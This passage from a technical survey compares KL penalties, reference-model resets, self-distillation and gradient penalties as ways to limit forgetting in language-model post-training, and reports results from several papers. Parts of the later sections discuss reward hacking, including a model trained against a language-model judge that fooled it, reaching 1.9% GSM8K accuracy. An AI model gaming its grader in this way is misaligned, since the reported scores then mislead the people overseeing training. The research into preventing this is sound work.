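Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, first released in October 2025, using Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), MMLU or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, then tested it on the other tasks, plus math and safety. The supervised training data were correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Supervised training on MMLU raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on that task by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on the others by an average of 38.5. Training with GRPO instead raised its MMLU score by 14.6 points, with no loss on the other tasks.

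These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with beta at 0.05. Removing it made little difference except for the Llama models trained on IFEval, where the penalty improved the trade-off between learning and forgetting. Models trained with REINFORCE, which lacks GRPO's advantage estimate, learned less but also forgot little in most cases.

Self-SFT and Iterative-SFT both train a model on its own answers. Self-SFT uses correct answers that the starting model generated once, before training. Iterative-SFT has the current model generate new answers at the start of each epoch. Self-SFT caused a great deal of forgetting, while Iterative-SFT reached the accuracy of ordinary supervised fine-tuning with little or no forgetting.

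If the filter for correct answers were random, the starting model would be a fixed point of Self-SFT, and the frozen data would even pull the policy back if it drifted. With an informative filter, these properties do not prevent severe forgetting. With unlimited data, Self-SFT would lead to the filtered model, which is the nearest perfect policy, so its target does not cause the forgetting. The finite dataset and the learning rate are more likely causes.

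Chen and colleagues also tested the KL rule from *RL's Razor* and found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, so KL divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. The table lists the average loss on other tasks in percentage points, followed in parentheses by the forward KL divergence, estimated from 100 examples.

| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT on another model's answers | GRPO |
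|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) | 0.9 (34.9) |

GRPO has the lowest KL divergence and the least forgetting in every row. Between the two supervised methods, the one with lower KL divergence often forgets more. On MMLU, for example, Self-SFT moved both models less but made them forget more. KL divergence is even less reliable for comparing forgetting across tasks. The Llama model lost nothing at 70.6 nats on Countdown, while the Qwen model lost 14 points at 3 nats on MMLU. KL divergence on the new task is a reasonable warning sign within one setup, but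 no single threshold works for all setups. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) likewise reports that output KL does not fully predict forgetting, and finds that reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's internal circuits.

Results in practice can also be far from the ideal guarantee, which would give 20 nats at this beta instead of 70.6. This does not strictly violate the guarantee, which applies to the reverse KL divergence and an exact gradient.

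To build intuition, Chen and colleagues simulated a policy as a mixture of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Minimizing the reverse KL divergence, as reinforcement learning does, moved the new curve and left the old one nearly intact. When the new task was far enough from the old knowledge, this method also caused forgetting. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves related results, but its target distribution already includes the old knowledge, whereas a reward for the new task alone contains no information about it.

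### The learning rate as a rival explanation

Two papers from late 2026 argue that earlier comparisons gave on-policy data too much credit. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reran the Llama MMLU experiment from *Retaining by Doing*. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO on MMLU with essentially no loss of other abilities. On tool use with Qwen2.5-7B, similar changes lowered the new-task score by 1.03 points and reduced the loss of earlier abilities by 9.27 points.

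Chen and colleagues tried a lower learning rate with Self-SFT. It reduced forgetting, but the model never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten epochs. Batch size may explain the difference. Joshi and colleagues point out that smaller batches give the model more steps in the same number of epochs, which a low learning rate needs.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) ran a cleaner test in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama student to match the token probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The student wrote the responses in some runs and the teacher wrote them in others, while the rest of the setup stayed the same. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 5×10⁻⁵, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. The source of the responses made much less difference, and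 at the same learning rate, the teacher's responses usually caused slightly less forgetting.

This is the best evidence that on-policy data alone does not protect a model. But the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning, because distillation gives the student a full set of target probabilities at every token, while a policy gradient has only a reward. It also may not hold for students with more than the 1.5 billion parameters that Piskorz and colleagues tested.

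### Self-distillation

Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) is meant to provide the benefits of on-policy data when a developer has example answers but no reward. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher receives the prompt and an example answer. The student receives only the prompt, writes a response, and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token.

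If the example has no effect on the teacher, the teacher and student assign the same probabilities and the update is exactly zero, so SDFT passes a version of the zero-reward test. An irrelevant example is a harder test because it can still change the teacher's style. Suppose it shifts the teacher's probabilities for A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The forward KL loss then changes the student's logits by +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, whether or not A is a better answer.

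SDFT also has no fixed anchor to the starting model. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, so the teacher doesn't change suddenly, but it gradually drifts away from the starting model along with the student. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), this line of work claims to change the policy minimally. *iSDFT* (2026) places SDFT at the opposite extreme, because SDFT pulls the student all the way to the teacher instead of using the teacher only as a direction.

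Joshi and colleagues compared SDFT with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B, choosing each method's settings for the best sum of new and retained accuracy.

| New task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | SDFT gain | SDFT loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The methods perform similarly on the first two tasks, but SDFT is clearly better on the third. On the bar exam task, with forgetting limited to 3 points, SDFT gained 18.5 points and supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. On-policy data may therefore be most valuable as protection against poorly chosen settings, especially when a developer cannot measure every ability worth keeping.

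### On-policy runs that forget

Most evidence for on-policy training comes from experiments with one new task at a time. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images and text, on five recent visual reasoning tasks in sequence. The table gives average accuracy immediately after each task and after the whole sequence.

| Method | Right after each task | After all five |
|---|---|---|
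| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| GSPO, a variant without a KL penalty | 70.1 | 55.9 |

Every method caused forgetting, and supervised fine-tuning caused the most. GRPO without the KL penalty also lowered the model's average on general benchmarks from 59.5 to 53.1. Luo and colleagues argue that the usual penalty fails because it measures KL divergence on the current task's prompts. In their results for this model, however, the penalty reduced the fall in accuracy from 10.9 points to 6.5. But across three model sizes, it lowered accuracy on new tasks and did not consistently improve final accuracy.

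*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that sequential reinforcement learning caused little forgetting in robot models. Forgetting returned when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning, or when any of the other contributing factors was removed.

On-policy training can even erase progress on its own training task. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) saved the above-average responses from GRPO runs without a KL penalty. They then trained fresh copies of the starting model on these responses, either in their original order or shuffled, with otherwise identical data and settings.

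Forgetting was measured as the drop in each problem's success rate from its best earlier value. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on coding, it averaged 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled one. The original order produced more forgetting in all six setups, although it gave higher final accuracy in two of them.

Shen and colleagues argue that models lose earlier abilities because changes in the policy alter which problems provide a training signal. If a model stops solving a problem entirely, every response earns zero reward, so it gets no signal to help it recover. Mixing in successful responses from earlier in the run reduced the loss of earlier abilities in all six setups. This does not contradict *Retaining by Doing*, where models given supervised training on GRPO's responses forgot only slightly more than models trained with GRPO. Chen and colleagues measured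 accuracy on other tasks, while Shen and colleagues followed individual problems from the same kind of task.

### Separating the three explanations

A model might keep its earlier abilities because the reference model is a fixed point at the start, a restoring force acts during training, or the data is on-policy. The table shows which of these conditions each experiment meets. The first column assumes that the reward or filter is uninformative.

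| Training | Fixed point at the start | Restoring force | On-policy data | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on another model's answers | No | No | No | Severe, or slight with careful tuning |
| Self-SFT | Yes | Toward its own correct answers | At first | Severe at the usual settings |
| Iterative-SFT | Yes | No lasting one | Approximately | Mild or none |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | Yes | No | Yes | Slight on one task, larger over several |
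| SFT with a KL penalty | No | Yes | No | Slight |
| DPO | Yes | Weak | No | Large in some runs |

Of the explanations for why models keep earlier abilities, the fixed point has the weakest support. Self-SFT and DPO both have it, but models trained with self-SFT still forget, and one Llama 3 model lost much of its math ability after DPO in Meng and colleagues' experiments. The ShiQ ablation isolates the fixed point, but it compares reward and KL divergence, not earlier abilities. A direct test would train models on the same preference pairs with DPO and with a reference-free version of it, using the same learning rates, and measure forgetting in both.

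The evidence for a restoring force comes from *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which added a KL penalty toward the original model to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The outside data still moves the model at the first step, and none of it is on-policy. Even so, a beta of 0.001 substantially reduced forgetting, and the model learned the new material slightly better than without the penalty. A restoring force can therefore work without the other two properties, though the GRPO runs in *RL's Razor* show that it is not always necessary.

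Iterative-SFT is the strongest evidence for on-policy data, because it differs from Self-SFT mainly in refreshing the responses. Piskorz and colleagues' results limit how general the effect of on-policy data can be. The learning rate seems to matter at least as much as any of the three explanations, so a comparison that tunes it only for the new task is weak evidence of which method forgets less.

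### Keeping or dropping the KL penalty

There is a good case for dropping the penalty in a short on-policy run on one task with a reliable grader. *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* found little forgetting without it, and the penalty can slow learning. It also requires computing the reference model's log-probabilities for every new response. Luo and colleagues note that DAPO and GSPO, two recent variants of GRPO, omit the penalty.

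There is more reason to keep the penalty when responses come from an older policy, as in the asynchronous runs that Shah and colleagues could stabilize only with a penalty. The same is true of long runs, where noise has more time to accumulate, and of graders that may reward wrong answers. With such graders, the penalty limits how far the policy moves for each unit of false reward, though it cannot make them reliable.

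A developer who mainly wants to protect earlier abilities should also apply the penalty to prompts that use them. In the supervised experiments, combining a KL penalty with replay, which mixes in text resembling the model's earlier training data, worked better than either method alone. With beta at 0.001, the combination cut forgetting more than sevenfold, and the model learned as much as under standard fine-tuning. When no suitable prompts are available, *CFA* (2026) proposes comparing the policy with the frozen reference model on a fixed set of content-free inputs. This penalty is zero when the two models agree, so adding it keeps the reference model as a fixed point.

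## Changing the reference model

A KL penalty preserves the starting model's abilities, but it also opposes some of the changes from training, which can slow further learning in a long run. A developer can then lower beta or replace the reference model with a more recent copy of the policy. In theory, both changes lead to the same optimum. But replacing the reference model also moves the fixed point and removes the pull toward the original model.

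### When a fixed reference gets in the way

ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long reinforcement learning runs, resets the reference model periodically. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) explains that ProRL does this because the accumulated KL divergence comes to dominate the objective and stalls training after a few hundred steps. At each reset, the training program copies the current policy into the reference model and clears the optimizer's stored averages.

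Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, applied such resets to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model over eight consecutive runs, with beta at 0.0001. They reset when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When they extended the first run without a reset, its coding score dropped sharply. When they reset and kept the other settings the same, validation scores kept improving. The reset also cleared the optimizer state, so the comparison doesn't establish which change helped.

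It is also doubtful that the KL term dominated the updates at such a small beta. GRPO's advantages average zero within each group, so the reward part of the logged loss stays near zero, and even a tiny KL term can look large beside it. *Scaling Up RL* uses k3 in the loss, so the KL coefficient for a token that has become more likely cannot exceed beta, while a typical advantage is about 1. If a token has become less likely, the coefficient reaches 1 only after the token's probability has fallen ten-thousandfold.

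A fixed reference also cannot protect skills the model learns during training. Shen and colleagues tried betas of 0.001 and 0.01 on math. Both limited the model's gains, and it still lost more of its new successes than with replay. On coding, where the starting model could already solve most problems given enough attempts, the larger beta preserved this ability well.

### Several rounds equal one round at a smaller beta

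Suppose training reaches the exact optimum, then resets the reference model to that policy and repeats. Each round multiplies the current probabilities by the same factor, so after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{k-1}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is the optimum of a single round at $\beta/k$. If the rounds use different betas, their reciprocals add.

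The table applies this to the running example, with a reward of 1 for response A and beta at 1.

| Rounds | Equivalent single beta | Probability of A | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.067 | 0.328 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.953 | 0.031 | 0.502 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00003 | 0.693 |

The logged KL divergence from the current reference shrinks from round to round while the distance from the original model grows. A developer who resets the reference therefore needs to keep the original checkpoint and measure drift against it. After $k$ exact rounds, the maximum KL divergence from the original model is $k$ times the ceiling given in the previous section.

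### Resets make noise permanent

Immediately after a reset, every log-ratio is zero and the current policy is the new fixed point. That policy passes the zero-reward test even if it is far from the original model.

Between resets, the penalty corrects only movement away from the latest reference. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, noise and the penalty balanced at a KL divergence of about 0.02. A reset makes the shifted model the new reference, and the next round adds another shift. If each round is long enough for noise and the penalty to rebalance, the KL divergence from the original model grows by about 0.02 per round, reaching roughly 0.1 after five.

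Consistent errors grow faster. Suppose a grader always gives response C 0.05 too much reward and beta is 0.1. With a fixed reference, this error multiplies C's odds against an equally good response by 1.65. Replacing the reference with the newly trained model after each round increases the factor to 148 after ten exact rounds. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) raises the same concern about repeated rounds of DPO, where bias from noisy labels enters the next reference and carries over into later training.

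In the extreme case, a program resets the reference to the current policy after every gradient step. The policy then always equals the reference when the program computes the KL gradient, so the penalty has no expected effect at any beta.

### How resets can speed up training

Two training methods with the same optimum can take very different amounts of time to reach it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that policy gradient training can make the best response extremely rare before favoring it, even while the average reward rises. They call this coverage collapse.

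The running example shows how the process can begin. Suppose C earns a reward of 1, A earns 0.9 and B earns 0, so the average reward is 0.65. A gradient step changes each response's logit in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.125 for A and 0.07 for C. C's odds against A therefore fall, even though C earns the higher reward, because A is more common. At the KL-regularized optimum, C's odds against A would be higher than under the reference model.

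Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the starting model gives the best response at least a sixth of the probability, yet plain policy-gradient training needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to come within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward. This holds even with exact gradients and at any strength of KL penalty toward the starting model. A strong penalty would prevent the collapse, but would also keep the policy too far from the maximum reward.

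Resets allow a strong penalty in each round without limiting the final reward. If every round reaches its exact optimum, the shortfall after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{\beta\log C}{T},$$

where $C$ is the average number of attempts the starting model needs to produce a best response. If only A earns a reward in the running example, $C$ is 2 and the limit at beta 1 is $0.693/T$.

Each round need not reach its optimum exactly, but the proof requires it to come very close, within about 0.00002 nats for $C=2$ and ten rounds. The full guarantees also assume that training adjusts only a final layer on top of frozen features. Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps on each batch of responses. Their theory supports optimizing more thoroughly before each reset.

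### Moving references in DPO

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference model during preference training. Their method, TR-DPO, has two versions. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every $\tau$ steps. A soft update blends the two sets of weights after every step:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}.$$

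A hard update returns every margin to zero and every pair's weight to one half, so DPO starts increasing the margins again on pairs it had already learned. IPO's target also moves, because it is defined relative to the reference. At a regularization strength of 0.1, the log-odds shift stops at 5 with a fixed reference, but each full round of training after a hard update adds another 5.

With a soft update, the reference follows the policy very closely. If the policy moves steadily and $\alpha$ is 0.8, the reference trails it by about a quarter of a step, so the margins stay near zero and the loss exerts almost no pull. DPO and IPO then have nearly the same gradient, up to scale. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores at $\alpha=0.8$ and $\tau=32$ for two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models fit this analysis.

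| Loss | Base, fixed | Base, soft | Base, hard | Instruct, fixed | Instruct, soft | Instruct, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |

DPO and IPO differ by about four to five points with a fixed reference, but by about two points or less with a moving one. The improvements are large, although the fixed-reference scores come from Meng and colleagues' earlier runs. Results on narrower tasks are less consistent. With a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, soft-update TR-DPO did worse than plain DPO on both dialogue and summarization.

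Gorbatovski and colleagues also varied beta on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. At high KL divergence from the original model, the moving-reference versions produced better responses than the fixed-reference ones, so lowering beta was not enough to match them. They attribute this to DPO's loss flattening as margins grow, which makes it hard to reverse a fall in the probability of the chosen responses. In their account, updating the reference model restores the loss's curvature. GPT-4 judged the responses in this test, which used 150 prompts.

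### Resets compared with a weaker beta

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets do more than weaken the penalty. They trained four models to summarize Reddit posts, using a learned reward model. A separate 8-billion-parameter "gold" reward model supplied the preference labels and judged the final summaries, so the experiment had a known true reward. They used Dr. GRPO and usually reset the reference every 200 steps. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won against reference summaries.

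| Model | Before preference training | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets helped GRPO considerably in three of the four models but made little difference to DPO.

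For Pythia 1B, no fixed beta matched the resets. One comparison used a beta of 0.3 with resets and 0.06 without them, two settings that have the same theoretical optimum after five rounds. By step 1,200, the two runs had similar scores from the learned reward model, but the gold score was significantly higher with resets. Another run, which kept the original reference and used $\beta/i$ in round $i$, did better than a constant beta but worse than the resets.

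The runs match the theory only approximately, because they put the KL estimate in the loss. If that estimate is k3, as is typical for GRPO, the penalty is on the forward KL divergence, and the rule for combining rounds no longer holds exactly. In the running example, two rounds at beta 1 then give A a probability of 0.841, while one round at beta 0.5 gives 0.809. This does not affect the sweep over fixed betas, which is the stronger evidence.

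Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit of resetting the reference model to implicit gradient regularization, the tendency of gradient descent to settle where the objective is flat. At a sharp peak, a small change in the weights greatly reduces the reward. They argue that such peaks often reflect errors in the reward model. In a Pythia 1B run, the gradient grew after each reset and shrank once the reward leveled off. The sharpness of the peak and the reward model's error on the policy's own responses shrank with it. Longer rounds also gave better results, as expected under this explanation.

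These measurements show that flatness and accuracy change together, but not that flatness causes the accuracy. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which language models do not have. For the $\beta/i$ schedule, the paper also suggests a different reason, that a reset keeps the policy near the good region found in the previous round.

### Penalizing the gradient directly

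The explicit alternative subtracts $\gamma\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2$ from the expected reward $J$ and uses no KL penalty. The program computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. It uses the difference between the two gradients to work out how to change the weights so that the gradient gets smaller.

On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, Ackermann and colleagues compared this method with the others, using GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge.

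| Qwen2.5 model | No penalty | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |

The gradient penalty performed best at every model size, while resetting the reference model beat the ordinary KL penalty only at the smallest size. When the team repeated the whole 1.5B pipeline twice with new seeds, resets did best in the run with the most accurate reward model.

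The gradient penalty helped most when the model could fool the grader. On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained against a language-model judge reached 67.8% accuracy with the gradient penalty, 55.5% with a KL penalty and 1.9% with neither.

With a constant reward, both gradients are zero at every policy, so the gradient penalty provides no restoring force toward the starting model.

### Starting away from the reference

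A developer can also choose a reference that differs from the starting model. Pre-DPO, from Pan and colleagues, first trains a model with DPO or SimPO. That model becomes the "guiding" reference for a second DPO run, which starts from the original model and uses the same data.

Training then starts at a nonzero margin. If the guide has shifted a pair's log-odds by $h_g$ toward the chosen response, the starting margin is $-\beta h_g$ and the pair's weight is $\sigma(\beta h_g)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a shift of 5 gives a weight of 0.62 and a shift of −5 gives 0.38. Pairs that the first run learned therefore get more weight than pairs that conflicted with it.

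With coin-toss labels, the guide is the fixed point. Suppose the guide gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, and all three pairs are equally common. The first update is then expected to change their logits by +0.0007, −0.0002 and −0.0005, which moves the original model toward the guide.

If both stages used DPO and reached their exact optima, Pre-DPO would give the same result as two ordinary rounds, because the starting point does not affect the optimum. Any advantage over two rounds must therefore come from the path training takes. Across Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B models, Pre-DPO raised length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores by an average of 2.5 points.

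*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes diffusion image generators using the pretrained model with classifier-free guidance as the reference. Classifier-free guidance runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference, so the image follows the prompt more closely. The policy generates its training images without guidance, but the KL penalty compares it with the guided pretrained model. The unguided version would be a weak reference that pulls the policy toward poor images.

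Without a reward signal, this penalty trains the model to reproduce the effect of guidance. The full method multiplies the penalty by each image's raw reward, which lies between 0 and 1. A reward of zero removes the penalty and leaves the model unchanged, while a constant reward of 1 moves it toward the guided model. This movement is deliberate, but a test with zero reward would not detect it.

### A fixed anchor beside a moving reference

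Zhu and colleagues also use a second reference, which slowly follows the policy. The KL-regularized objective shows what such a combination can do. Let $\beta_m$ be the weight on the moving reference and $\beta_f$ the weight on the fixed one. If the moving reference resets after each exact round, the log-ratio $\rho$ to the fixed reference changes, up to a constant for each prompt, as

$$\rho_{t+1}(y)=\frac{\beta_m\,\rho_t(y)+r(x,y)}{\beta_m+\beta_f}.$$

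With a penalty of weight $\beta_m$ toward the moving reference and $\beta_f$ toward the fixed one, the model's displacement from the fixed reference settles at $r/\beta_f$, the ordinary optimum for that reference. The moving reference limits how far the model moves in each round but doesn't change where training ends. With zero reward, each round multiplies any displacement by $\beta_m/(\beta_m+\beta_f)$. If $\beta_m = 1$ and $\beta_f = 0.1$, displacement caused by noise halves in about seven rounds instead of becoming permanent.

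The moving reference still needs to update slowly. When Zhu and colleagues let the reference follow the policy quickly in a task that rewarded legible text, training sped up, but the KL divergence from the pretrained model became unstable. The images degenerated into plain text on flat backgrounds.
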